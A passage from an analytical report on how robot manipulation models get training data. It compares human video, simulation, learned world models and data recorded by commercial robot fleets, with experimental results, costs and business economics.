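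### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

Kareer and colleagues tested separately whether human recordings help a robot decide what to do and whether they help it move correctly. For the spice rack and dresser, their model first outputs a short instruction, such as picking up a spice bottle, and then the movements to carry it out. Training only the instruction stage on human recordings gave the robot better plans, but it carried them out wrongly. When told to pick up a bottle, it sometimes took one that was already on the tray. Training only the movement stage on them caused the opposite problem, and the model kept giving the instruction to pick up a bottle long after the robot had done so. The robot did best with human recordings in both stages.

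Human video therefore teaches more than plans, but the movements it taught were mostly ones the robot could already make, in a new order or place. The toolbox task combined reaches, grasps and pushes that all appeared in the robot's own recordings. The *IronMind* results are similar, since extra data improved reaching much more than closing the fingers.

Skills transfer from humans to robots most easily when they depend least on the body. In 2025, Figure used human video, with no robot data, to train a humanoid to find its way around. The model only had to output a speed and a direction across the floor, which the robot's existing controls converted into steps. No similar controls are available for handling objects, where the result depends on the shape of the fingers and the friction of their surface.

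Web knowledge helps mainly with recognising objects and interpreting requests. Figure's *Helix* reports that the company's first model of this kind could pick up thousands of unfamiliar objects. One part of it, trained on web data, interpreted the scene and the request, while a separate, faster network controlled the movements.

Physical Intelligence tested how much each data source contributed to π0.5 by training the model without it. With every source included, the robot followed 86% of instructions involving familiar kinds of object. Without web data it still followed 86%, and its success rate fell only from 83% to 82%. Without recordings from other types of robot it followed 74%, and without recordings from fixed arms in many other homes it followed 66%. Data from other robots was clearly more valuable than web data for familiar objects, though web data should matter more for unfamiliar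 ones. The test robots' own recordings came to only about 400 hours.

Later models have transferred whole skills between robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded laundry with a robot that had no recordings of the task. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could perform tasks learned on one robot with two others, including a humanoid. This makes old data more valuable, because a company that buys a new robot doesn't have to collect all its data again. Someone must still have recorded the skill with some robot, or with a device that resembles one.

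On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra understood instructions well but failed at almost all precise work when it chose each movement itself. Helix 2.5, by contrast, made beds without starting from a web-trained model, partly because each version had only one chore and never had to work out what its owner wanted. A robot that takes varied requests around the house would need both knowledge and physical skill.

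### How much of the objection about touch remains

Brooks argued that video can't teach dexterity because it doesn't record what people feel. The results show that robots can learn more without recorded touch than he expected. After pretraining on recordings of people, GEN-1's robots folded boxes and packed phones, which involve a lot of pushing and sliding. As in Holson's Olympic tasks, many of the forces are visible on camera, for example when a cardboard flap bends.

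Generalist's pincers also avoid one weakness of teleoperation, because the wearer can feel a phone catch on the edge of its case and change the angle. The recording then includes that correction, even if it doesn't include the force that prompted it. Generalist also says people work faster and more fluidly with the pincers than with remote controls. Working with bare hands has the same advantage over teleoperation.

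Most of the tests, however, did not require precise control of force. A robot can squeeze a towel, a pillow or a soft toy much harder than necessary and still complete the chore. A ripe tomato or a wine glass would be a better test of Brooks's claim. Physical Intelligence did use eggs, which are fragile, but its robot had learned how to grip from its own recordings and learned only where to put each egg from the human ones.

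Figure's work suggests that touch becomes more important as tasks get finer. In 2025 Figure added force measurements to the inputs of its parcel-sorting robot, which *Scaling Helix* describes as a basic sense of touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* credits touch sensors and palm cameras with making new tasks possible, such as taking out single pills and pushing a syringe to dispense an exact amount. Because the palm cameras also helped, this doesn't prove that touch was essential. But Figure, which has the largest investment in human video, evidently doesn't expect ordinary cameras to be enough for every task.

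Human video might still supply most of the training for such tasks. A model could learn from video how to approach a pill bottle and tip it, then learn how a pill feels from a few hours of recordings made by a robot with touch sensors. If an hour of data is enough to learn a new robot's body, a similar amount might be enough to learn to interpret its touch sensors. None of these tests measured that, and touch may need much more data because contact varies with every material and grip. The lack of touch in human recordings no longer looks like a good reason to expect a long delay for towels, toys and boxes, but Brooks's objection still applies to finding keys in a bag or holding something slippery out of sight.

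## Whether simulation can replace physical data

A simulator supplies the contact forces and robot commands that human video lacks, and thousands of copies can run at once. In March 2025, NVIDIA reported generating 780,000 robot demonstrations, about 6,500 hours of data, in 11 hours. If simulated hours were as useful as real ones, a company could buy robot experience within days, as long as it could get enough chips.

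Simulated data has already replaced real data in several experiments on picking up and moving rigid objects. There is much less evidence that it can do so for cloth, liquids or tightly fitting parts.

### How a robot learns in simulation

A developer starts with a digital model of the robot and a scene, such as a counter with a mug on it. The program moves time forward in tiny steps, and at each step it calculates the forces wherever two surfaces touch. For friction, most simulators use some version of Coulomb's law:

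|f_t| ≤ μf_n

The force f_n presses the gripper against the mug, f_t acts along the mug's surface, and μ measures how well the two materials grip each other. The mug starts to slip when holding it would take an f_t greater than μf_n. Nobody knows the exact μ for an unfamiliar mug, and it changes when the mug is wet.

Developers deal with this uncertainty through domain randomisation, which means training a model under many random settings for friction, weight, lighting and so on. Training searches for the model parameters that give the highest average success rate across those settings. If a real kitchen falls within the range of settings, the model can treat it as one more variation. But changing the settings can't add an effect that the simulator's equations leave out. For example, a simulator that treats a sponge as rigid will be wrong at every friction setting.

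In a simulator, a robot can learn by trial and error, and the scene resets instantly after each attempt. Someone still has to write the rule that scores the attempts, and each new task may need a different one.

Generated demonstrations avoid that work. A planning program can produce them from scratch, or software can adapt a few human ones. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used NVIDIA tools that cut a person's simulated demonstration into segments and shift each one to fit a new layout. If the mug is ten centimetres further left, the grasping motion shifts by the same amount.

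Simulation is slower when it has to produce realistic camera images. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports generating 5,704 hours of demonstrations in about 6,500 graphics-processor hours, so each processor ran slightly slower than real time. *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports generating about 210 hours a day on eight graphics processors, slightly faster than real time on each. Both projects gained speed by running many copies of the simulation at once.

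The copies are cheap, though. *MolmoB0T* puts the computing cost at $2 to $5 per hour of robot data, and Tian and colleagues report less than $0.003 per demonstration, or about 25 cents an hour. Teleoperation costs about $40 an hour even at a large site, although the simulation figures probably exclude the cost of the engineers who built the system.

### From OpenAI's hand to walking robots

OpenAI showed the promise and limits of this method with a five-fingered robot hand. In 2018 the hand learned to turn a block to a requested position after about 100 years of simulated practice, which took roughly two days to run. In 2019 it learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube after about 13,000 simulated years. An ordinary solving program chose the moves, and a neural network controlled the fingers. The hand finished 60% of moderately scrambled cubes but only 20% of the hardest ones.

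The hand learned to handle only one object from those 13,000 years of simulated experience. That figure isn't comparable with Goldberg's 100,000 years of text, because trial and error produces an enormous number of failed attempts. Later projects have handled many more objects with far less simulated experience, partly because they start from demonstrations and models already trained to interpret images.

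Walking has transferred from simulation to real robots much more easily than handling objects has. In 2022 Rudin and colleagues published a method that taught a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, by training thousands of simulated copies on one graphics processor. Skild AI said in 2025 that it had trained a single controller on 100,000 simulated robot bodies, for the equivalent of a thousand years, and that the controller could adapt to damaged limbs. That result concerned movement, so it provides little evidence of how well the robots would handle objects.

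A walking robot uses the same legs everywhere, so engineers can measure their weight and motor performance once. It can rely on joint and balance sensors instead of camera images. If a foot lands a centimetre out of place, the next step can often correct the error. One scoring rule, such as moving at the requested speed without falling, works on almost any floor.

Every new object a robot handles has its own shape, weight and friction, and an error of a centimetre can knock over a glass. The robot also has to find the object on camera. *FetchMan* (2026) explains that simulating contact requires very accurate physics, while learning to see requires a wide variety of scenes. It is difficult to build a simulator that has both. Goldberg's doubts about simulated grippers concern the physics, and recent progress has come mostly from making scenes more varied.

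### Robots trained only in simulation

*MolmoB0T* reports the largest of these tests. A planning program produced 1.7 million demonstrations in 94,200 simulated environments, mostly of an arm picking things up and putting them down. A model trained on these demonstrations, with no real robot data, succeeded in 79.2% of 120 attempts in a real kitchen, workroom, bedroom and office. π0.5, whose developers had used more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2%.

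Some of that lead came from the model's design. When the team trained a model with the same design as π0 on the simulated demonstrations, it succeeded in 46.5% of attempts. This is a fairer measure of the data, and it still suggests that the simulated demonstrations were at least as useful for this job as the real ones. But the job was fairly simple. In a separate test, a different robot grasped a door handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, though hardware faults contributed to the failures.

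*SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to reduce the labour of building varied objects for simulation. For a task such as hanging up a mug, one agent searches the web for pictures of mugs and writes a program that generates many mugs with different heights, rims and handles. Other agents check that the program covers the common shapes and that each handle is a closed loop, so that the mug can hang. A person then demonstrates the task once in simulation, and the software adapts that demonstration to the other mugs and to new starting positions.

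The researchers tested the resulting models on real objects not used in training. The robot had to hang up a mug, put a pot on a cooktop, and put a charger in a drawer. With 10 simulated versions of each object and 1,000 demonstrations per task, the average score was 57.6%. With 160 versions and 16,000 demonstrations, scores were above 96% on all three tasks.

A smaller simulated dataset, with 40 versions of each object, beat 60 real demonstrations per task by 30% on average. But 60 demonstrations take only an hour or two to record, so a company could easily collect more. The experiment shows that simulation can supply variety cheaply, but not that it would beat a serious effort to collect real data for the same three tasks.

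Training in simulation has also produced a robot that did useful work. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Dynamic Object Manipulation on Conveyor Systems via Optimization Path Shaping*, trained a model mainly on simulated demonstrations and used it to collect tableware in a canteen. During training, they distorted colours and textures heavily at first, then gradually removed the distortion. This pushed the model to rely on the objects' shapes, which the simulator reproduced more faithfully than their appearance. Over seven days, the robot succeeded in 97.2% of more than 10,000 pickups, without any demonstrations from that canteen.

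That still leaves about 40 failures a day. Tableware on a conveyor belt is also much easier to simulate than a crowded sink, because the pieces are rigid and the belt brings them to the robot.

### Mixing simulated and real recordings

Most developers with some real data don't have to choose between the two. In mixed training, the program draws a share α of its examples from simulation and the rest from real recordings, and it minimises the combined error:

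L = αL_sim + (1 − α)L_real

Maddukuri and colleagues tried this on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, using 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. Some of the simulated data came from "digital cousins", which are rough copies of the real scenes. The rest came from simulations built before the real tasks were chosen.

| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% |
| Real and earlier simulations | 76.8% |
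| Real and digital cousins | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

Success at one task, closing a cabinet door, rose from 10% to 100%, which accounts for a good deal of the improvement. Without that task, the average still rises from 52% to 80%. The simulated data also helped with things missing from the real recordings. With new objects, the humanoid's success rate rose from 10% to 80%, and the arm's from 33% to 50%.

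The small amount of real data was essential. On one humanoid task, the best mixture was 99% simulated, and with it the robot succeeded 95% of the time. As the simulated share rose further, towards 99.9%, success fell to as low as 60%. NVIDIA also reported in 2025 that adding generated demonstrations to real data improved its humanoid model, GR00T N1, by 40%.

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, measured how much simulated demonstrations add to real ones. Their robot had to push a T-shaped block to a marked position. It succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts after training on 10 real demonstrations, 10 of 20 after training on 50, and all 20 after training on 150. Adding as many as 2,000 simulated demonstrations raised the number of successes to 14 with 10 real demonstrations and to 19 with 50.

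In follow-up experiments with more simulated data, the gains levelled off, and only more real data raised the limit. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model relies on real recordings where it has them and uses simulated ones to fill the gaps, so more simulation adds little once those gaps are full.

Even people who sell simulation don't expect it to remove the need for real data. Koetsier reports that Harry Mellsop, a co-founder of the simulation company Antioch, still regards real data as the gold standard. He recommends training mostly in simulation and using a small amount of real data to make the simulator more accurate.

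### Where simulation still fails

Programs that succeed in a simulator can still produce poor training data. Dai and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra write a program for each simulated object, and the programs completed the tasks more than 95% of the time. But models trained on the resulting demonstrations failed almost completely on the real robot. The programs made the simulated robot pause, change speed abruptly and often reach for objects that its wrist camera couldn't see. The programs could use the objects' exact positions, but a model that works from images had little to learn when the object was out of sight.

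Tian and colleagues found a similar gap between datasets. A model pretrained on their own data scored 60% on the easier version of a simulated test, and one pretrained on RoboCasa, an older simulated collection, scored 50%. On a real robot, the first model sorted rubbish successfully in 90% of attempts and the second in 23.3%. They credit their dataset's more realistic images and larger size.

Realistic images don't make up for inaccurate physics. Wei and colleagues used a second simulator to represent the real world, so they could control the differences between the two exactly. Removing the remaining difference in physics improved the robot's success by 15.5%. Removing the remaining visual difference reduced its success slightly, because the two simulators required different movements and the model could no longer distinguish them.

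Sensors also add errors. Real cameras blur and distort images, and they shift slightly in their mounts. When Maddukuri and colleagues left the simulated camera in its default position instead of roughly matching the real one, success on the humanoid's cup task fell from 95% to 70%. A rough match was enough, so this problem is manageable. Touch sensors would be harder to simulate, because their readings depend on how soft materials deform at the point of contact.

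Soft objects are the biggest gap in simulation. *MolmoB0T* leaves them out, and Maddukuri and colleagues name cloth and liquids as hard to simulate accurately. Tian and colleagues include soft objects in only 4 of their 70 tasks, based on scans of 20 real garments. Their pretrained model folded clothes about as well as π0 after further training on the task, so an approximate simulation of cloth may be good enough for the first stage of training. They still consider tying shoelaces or threading a needle too difficult to simulate.

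When a simulator is too inaccurate, robots can produce varied training data in the real world instead. In *WorldAug* (Kabir, He and colleagues, 2026), one robot repeated a pick-and-place task while another rearranged the objects around it. Starting from eight human demonstrations, the robots made 480 real recordings. After training on these recordings, the robot-control model π0.5 succeeded in 95.8% of attempts with the target in different positions, compared with 8.3% after training on 16 human demonstrations. This method saves human labour and captures real physics, but each recording still takes as long as the robot needs to do the task.

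### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces the simulator's equations with a neural network. The network takes the current camera images or sensor readings, o_t, and a proposed action, a_t, and predicts the next images or readings, o_{t+1}. It learns the probabilities p(o_{t+1} | o_t, a_t) from recordings. These can include video of towels and water, so nobody has to write equations for how they move.

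*A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers agree a world model should capture how the world changes and how actions affect it, but disagree about whether it must produce video or can predict a compressed description of the scene. A robot can use these predictions to compare possible actions before moving. Developers can also use them to generate training data or to test a model without a robot.

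World models still need real data. Ordinary video shows how objects move, but only recordings that include robot commands show what each command does. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model then controlled robot arms in two labs that had contributed no data, picking up and moving unfamiliar objects with success rates of 65% to 80%. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, which is too slow for most chores.

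NVIDIA's DreamGen (2025) used a video model to generate training data. The team adapted the model to a robot using real recordings, generated videos of the robot doing new things, and estimated its actions from those videos. Training on this data raised a humanoid's success rate with new behaviours from about 11% to 43% in a familiar setting, and from zero to about 29% in unfamiliar ones. These are large gains, but the robot still failed in most attempts.

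Some models predict both future images and the robot's actions. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes one trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. The model succeeded in 35% of attempts on a real arm. It did better than a different kind of model trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations, but this may be due to its design rather than the simulated data.

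If a world model's recordings contain few dropped glasses, it may predict that a poor grasp will succeed, and a robot that practises on such predictions will learn the poor grasp. Ordinary simulators mostly avoid this problem. Small errors also build up when a world model predicts many steps ahead. World models can reduce the amount of robot data needed, as V-JEPA 2's 62 hours suggest, but they depend on real recordings to predict the contacts that simulators also get wrong.

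### How many simulated hours replace a real one

In the most direct comparison, Tian and colleagues took one pretrained model and trained it further on either simulated or real demonstrations of the same task. For sorting rubbish and wiping a stain, 200 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as 200 real ones. For flipping packages and picking out a requested object, matching 200 real demonstrations took about 1,600 simulated ones. The model had already learned from the team's simulated data, which may have made the simulated demonstrations more useful to it than they would be to another model.

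| Task | Simulated data | Real data it roughly matched | Simulated per real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting rubbish, wiping a stain (Tian and colleagues) | 200 demonstrations | 200 demonstrations | 1 |
| Flipping packages, picking a requested object (Tian and colleagues) | About 1,600 demonstrations | 200 demonstrations | 8 |
| Broad pretraining (Tian and colleagues) | 7,433 hours | π0's data, about 10,000 hours | About 0.7 |
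| Pushing a block, with 50 real demonstrations already (Wei and colleagues) | Up to 2,000 demonstrations | Nearly 100 more demonstrations | About 20 |

The pretraining result matters most for the cost of a general robot. A model with π0's design, pretrained only in simulation, matched the original on nine real tasks after both received further training. Simulation therefore replaced real robot recordings in the broad stage of training, as human recordings have also done, but not in the final stage. The same research group later pretrained *InternVLA-A1* (2026) on a mix of simulated data, real robot recordings and human video, which suggests the group didn't think simulation was enough by itself.

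As simulated data accumulates, it also takes more simulated demonstrations to match one real one. In the experiments with two simulators, one of which represented the real world, Wei and colleagues found that the prediction error was roughly proportional to S^(−0.332)T^(−0.397), where S is the number of ordinary simulated demonstrations and T is the number of "real" ones. Adding one "real" demonstration therefore lowers the error about as much as adding 1.2S/T simulated ones. If a developer has 50 real demonstrations, the next real one is worth about 12 simulated ones when there are already 500 of those, and 48 when there are 2,000.

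If it takes 8 hours of simulation to replace one real hour, replacing that hour costs $2 when simulation costs 25 cents an hour and $40 when it costs $5. If it takes 48 hours, the cost rises to $12 and $240. At the higher price, simulation would then cost more than teleoperation at $40 an hour.

Simulators can now produce enough robot data, but the data needs to cover more kinds of tasks. At the speed and price that Tian and colleagues achieved, 100,000 graphics cards could generate 100,000 years of data in less than a year for roughly $220 million. Spread over their 70 tasks, that would be more than 1,400 years of data per task, nearly all of it repetitive. The money would be better spent simulating thousands of different tasks, including ones with cloth and food. AI agents can now build many of the rigid objects for these simulations, but researchers still have to improve the physics of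 the soft ones and check the results on real robots.

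## Whether working robots can supply the missing data

Unlike a simulator, a robot at work records how cloth, liquids and tight contact actually behave, and customers help to pay for the recordings. Many robot companies therefore plan to start with a narrow job, as Goldberg recommends. Once the robots do that job well enough for customers to pay for it, they record their successes and failures. The company retrains its model on these recordings, and the better model lets it sell more robots, which record more. Lindon Gao, who runs DYNA Robotics, told The Robot Report that the company's models "continuously improve with each customer deployment".

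### When the loop can grow

The robots' earnings have to cover their costs, including the people who help them. For each robot, the monthly profit is

profit = fee − cost of the robot − wage × hours of human help

Suppose, for illustration, that a customer pays $3,000 a month for a robot that costs $1,500 a month to build and maintain and works 400 hours. If one person at $20 an hour looks after four robots, each robot uses 100 hours of help and loses $500 a month, so the company can't grow without investors. If the same person can look after eight, each robot earns $500. The amount of human help can therefore determine whether a robot makes money.

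The robots also have to record their failures in a useful form. The investment research firm Sacra reports in *Dyna Robotics* that DYNA's robots send their sensor data to a second model that labels each attempt as a success or a failure, so people don't have to watch every recording. But knowing that a robot failed is less useful than having a demonstration of what it should have done. The robot gets that demonstration if a remote operator picks up the item with the robot's own arm, but not if a warehouse worker picks it up by hand.

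Finally, recordings from one site have to help robots at other sites. Otherwise a company with a thousand sites would need as much new data for the next one as it did for the first. Contracts could also restrict sharing, since a customer may not want its recordings to improve a robot that a competitor rents.

### Learning from a robot's own attempts

A developer can't treat a robot's attempts as demonstrations, because a model that imitated all of them would also learn the mistakes. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Physical Intelligence's method for avoiding this problem. The company's announcement of the model (Physical Intelligence, *π\*0.6*, 2025) compares the method to learning from a good teacher, who demonstrates, then corrects, then leaves the student to practise.

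The team pretrained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then trained it on demonstrations of one task, such as assembling boxes. The robot then attempted that task hundreds of times. During some attempts, an expert watched and took over by teleoperation when something went wrong. People later judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

A second network, called the value function, learned from these results to estimate how many more steps the robot needed to finish. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt carries a large penalty, so a situation's value V is roughly minus the number of steps left. The team used it to calculate the advantage of each action, meaning how much better things went than expected:

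A = (points over the next N steps) + V(after those steps) − V(before)

Suppose the network estimates that a half-folded shirt needs 100 more steps. If it estimates 80 after ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If the robot instead drops a sleeve during those ten steps and the estimate rises to 120, the advantage is −10 − 120 + 100 = −30.

The program labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. It labels all human corrections positive because the team assumes that experts correct well. The model then trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input, and learns to associate each label with a different quality of movement. When the robot works, the program always supplies the positive label. The team can repeat the process, retraining each time from the original pretrained model because this helped to stop the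 behaviour drifting from round to round.

| Task | Attempts in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding t-shirts and shorts | 300, with no human corrections | 50% more items folded per hour; over 90% success |
| Assembling and labelling boxes | 600 alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Folding one t-shirt with the collar up | 600, with no human corrections | 97% success |

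Practice more than doubled the robots' successes per hour on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved their failure rate. Amin and colleagues compared these results with those of a model that had already trained on demonstrations of the task, so the improvement comes from the new attempts and corrections. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used.

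These gains needed little data. Each t-shirt attempt had a 200-second limit, so 300 attempts took at most 17 robot-hours, or about four hours on four robots. The box attempts had a ten-minute limit, so a round took at most 160 robot-hours. By contrast, in the *GE-Act 2.0* tests, a hundredfold increase in broad data cut failures by only about a third. Those robots faced unfamiliar objects, which is harder, but a company that wants one job done well should still have its robots practise that job.

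More practice doesn't always help immediately. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and rose only after the second. People also had to reset the scene, judge the results and provide corrections, so the practice cost much more than the robot-hours suggest. In paid work, the customer's next box resets the scene at no extra cost, but people still have to deal with any boxes the robot crushes.

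Each further improvement takes more attempts because failures become rarer. A robot that fails 10% of the time produces 60 failures in 600 attempts. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it needs 60,000 attempts to produce as many. A lab would struggle to run that many, but a hundred working robots that each handle 500 items a day would reach that number in just over a day. This is probably the best argument for deployment data, because paid work produces the rare failures that a robot must overcome to go from a good demonstration to a reliable product.

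Practice on single tasks has also contributed to a general model. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 partly on data that robots recorded while running earlier models. Live in the Future, a technology blog, reports that π0.7 matched the company's specialised models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes. So one model can acquire the skills of several specialised ones, which is useful for a company with many customers. But this result doesn't show that the specialised models' practice helped π0.7 with new tasks.

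### What commercial fleets have recorded

Ambi Robotics has the best-documented fleet. By January 2025 its more than 80 package-sorting robots had recorded over 200,000 hours of paid work. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg's *PRIME-1* describes a model that the company pretrained on 20 million images from this work. Compared with the models already in use, it reduced the error in judging distances by 19% and in predicting whether a grasp would succeed by 16%.

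Satish and colleagues don't report how many fewer packages the robots dropped, so the benefit to a customer is unclear. The new model also had a different design, which may account for some of the improvement. The researchers tested the value of Ambi's own images separately, and found that pretraining on public images instead raised the error in judging distances by 23%. But the public collections were probably much smaller, so this doesn't prove that an hour of warehouse images is more useful than an hour of public ones.

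Ambi had used only about a tenth of its data for these tasks. Satish and colleagues attribute this to cost and computing, and say the error was still falling as the data grew. A larger computing budget could therefore have brought Ambi improvements sooner than a larger fleet. The company has also built its package-stacking system on the model, which is evidence that the model transfers to a related job.

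Amazon has a far larger fleet, but most of it can't pick anything up. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* ("A million robots later, Amazon is still working on picking") reports that in October 2026 the company had more than a million robots, of which only a few thousand were arms that handle goods or parcels (仲庆元, 2026). When Amazon licensed a model from the robotics company Covariant, which looked after hundreds of robots, *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* predicted that the deal would increase Covariant's installed base by several orders of magnitude. But the increase in robots that could use a picking model was much smaller.

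Amazon improved its Robin arm, which lifts parcels out of a pile, by training a model on records of real grasps from past work. The model predicts which parcel the arm can pick up most reliably. The success rate rose from 92.28% to 93.73%, which cut failures by about 19%.

Vulcan, which takes goods from crowded shelves, needed much more help. Between January and March 2025 it attempted 5,157 picks and completed 4,690, or 90.9%. It also passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it couldn't plan a way to reach the item. These figures suggest it completed about 73% of the requests it received. That is far below the success rate of over 99% that roboticists quote for warehouse picking, though the figures are from early in Vulcan's use and its performance may have improved since. When Vulcan can't take an item, the whole shelf may have to be moved again, this time to a person. The rejected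 requests also leave a gap in the data, because Vulcan never tried them and so recorded nothing about how to do them.

DYNA's robots do more delicate work. Those in hotels and laundries run for up to 16 hours a day, heise online reports. Early commercial runs went less well than the company's 24-hour napkin test. *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the robots folded about 480 napkins in an 18-hour shift, against a target of 1,500. Later they reached nearly 1,600 a day, and the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung began to install them in August 2026. The loop should produce this kind of progress, but DYNA also changed its models, so recordings from the job may not explain all of the improvement.

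SiliconANGLE (2025) reports DYNA's claim that its robot's skill at folding napkins partly carried over to folding laundry, filling cups and working at a new customer's site. In 2025 Gao went further, saying the robot "simply works out of the box" in new environments. The company's later figures are more modest. At customer sites where it had no training, DYNA-1 passed 46% of the time, while its successor, DYNA-2, passed 87% of the time.

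The large improvement from 46% to 87% doesn't seem to have come mainly from the fleet. DYNA pretrained DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of first-person video of people, and DYNA Robotics (2026) attributes the model's scaling law entirely to human data. The fleet couldn't have supplied nearly as much. If each towel took as long as a napkin did in the 24-hour test, the 200,000 towels folded for DYNA's first ten clients amount to about 5,600 hours. DYNA already had working robots and paying customers, but it still used human video to get breadth.

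Figure's factory work was on a similar scale. In November 2025 the company reported that its humanoids had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 metal parts for welding, with a target of no human interventions in a shift. At its August 2026 rate, Figure's Index app receives 1,250 hours of video in about 42 minutes. Figure learned from the factory how its hardware holds up and what a manufacturer expects, but the work added very little to the total data.

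### Remote operators in the home

Homes offer the variety that warehouses lack, but no robot is yet reliable enough to work in them alone. A company can still put one there if a person steers it through whatever it can't do. The company then collects a demonstration in a new home, with that family's own dishes and clothes, while the customer gets the chore done. As the model improves, the operator should have less to do.

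1X took this approach with NEO. When it opened orders in October 2025, it priced the robot at $20,000 or $499 a month, and offered remote operators for chores that NEO hadn't learned. If each robot costs 1X $20,000 and lasts five years, $333 of each monthly payment goes toward the robot. The remaining $166 pays for about 11 hours of an operator's time a month at $15 an hour, or 22 minutes a day. A teleoperated robot is too slow to do most families' dishes and laundry in that time. Cheaper operators abroad would help, but repairs and support would take some of the money.

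Customers' homes would be a very good source of data if enough families signed up. Even at 11 hours a month each, 10,000 homes would produce 110,000 hours of teleoperation a month, about as much as Scale AI's whole collection in late 2025. At $40 an hour, that data would otherwise cost a company $4.4 million a month, and the company would struggle to find 10,000 different homes to record in.

Owners would be letting a stranger see inside their home and move a robot around it. The cameras could record children, medicines, bank letters and visitors who never agreed to be filmed. Someone who broke into the system could control the robot as well as watch. 1X planned to let owners choose when an operator connected, blur people in the picture and put rooms off limits. But if a family closes off its bedrooms and bathroom, the robot can't collect data there.

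People who film chores for Index have accepted a similar loss of privacy, but they are paid and decide what to film, whereas NEO's owners pay the company. A business may be an easier first customer than a family, because it already has security cameras and its managers can agree on what the robot may record. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reports that the Japanese company Telexistence has more than 300 robots in convenience stores. That provides a few hundred different places to collect data without entering anyone's home, although the stores are much more alike than kitchens are.

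### A million hours of the same job

The main objection to deployment data is that paying customers want robots to repeat the same tasks, so a large fleet can record a huge number of hours without learning much that is new. Suppose Amazon has 3,000 arms and each works 16 hours a day. They could record about 17.5 million hours, or 2,000 years of data, every year. At that rate Amazon alone would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in five decades. It plans to double the number of arms in 2026, and if it kept doubling them it would get there much sooner. But nearly all of the data would show arms moving parcels and boxed goods. In Lin and colleagues' mouse experiment, adding demonstrations in the same places stopped helping after about 400, and a warehouse arm can pass that number in an hour or two.

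Supporters of the loop can reply that a company's robots don't have to stay with their first job. DYNA has gone from napkins to towels and then to Taku, a robot with a humanoid upper body. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports that, according to the company, Taku can load washing machines, chop vegetables and stock shelves. Each new job gives the fleet different objects to record, and some of the old skills carry over.

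But skills carry over mainly between similar jobs, and customers will expect a robot to do a new job acceptably from the first week. The first data on that job therefore has to come from demonstrations, human video or simulation.

The objection matters most if working robots are meant to replace those sources, and less if they only have to complete the training. DYNA-2 learned about many tasks and places from human video, while the π\*0.6 experiments show that a few hundred attempts can make a robot much faster and more reliable at a single task. Repetition helps here, because the company wants to find everything that can go wrong when a robot handles the same napkin.

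### What investors can pay for

Investors can start the loop before it pays for itself. The robot that loses $500 a month would make a profit if it needed half as much help. If the need for help falls with data as a power law with an exponent of 0.3, halving that need takes ten times the data. A hundred such robots would record 40,000 hours in their first month and have ten times as much after nine more. The losses over those nine months would be less than $450,000, which is small for a robotics company.

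If the exponent is 0.1, halving the help the robots need takes about 1,000 times the data. The hundred robots would need 85 years to collect that much. Ten thousand robots could do it in about ten months, and investors would have to cover losses of roughly $50 million. Companies have raised more than that. DYNA has published no revenue figures, but it raised $120 million in 2025, and Faisal reports that it was in talks in December 2026 to raise another $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion.

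Finding work for 10,000 robots that still need constant help would be harder. DYNA expects to have only hundreds in use by the first half of 2027. A lower fee would attract some customers, but the fee is often a small part of what a bad robot costs them. A restaurant that runs out of folded napkins has to pull someone out of the kitchen, and when a robot arm gets stuck in a warehouse, shelves back up behind it. So customers test a few robots before they order more. Sixteen months passed between the launch of DYNA-1 and the start of the installation at Din Tai Fung, though DYNA had plenty of money for most of that time.

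Customers also drop robots that don't suit them. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several arms that work together, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). This happened even though Amazon had the money, the warehouses and no outside customer to persuade. Amazon is keeping the underlying technology, but Blue Jay will no longer record data from its work.

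## Which steps money cannot shorten

Money did little to speed up DYNA's customers or to save Amazon's Blue Jay. If it has as little effect in much of robotics, a larger budget will bring reliable robots only slightly sooner.

The strongest version of the optimists' claim is that ten times the money would bring general manipulation about ten times sooner. They argue that nearly all the time goes into recording, training and trials, and that a company can divide each of these among as many people, chips or robots as it can pay for. A rich company, they say, can also build every kind of hand at once if nobody knows which will work, and pay for a second production line if a supplier is slow.

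Pessimists argue that ten times the money would barely change the date. Engineers have to wear out the second version of a robot hand before they can design a good third one. Developers don't know which training recordings to buy until a robot fails without them, so early spending may go on the wrong kind. Customers need months to trust a machine, and more money can't guarantee that someone will come up with a missing idea this year.

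### Work that divides and work that waits

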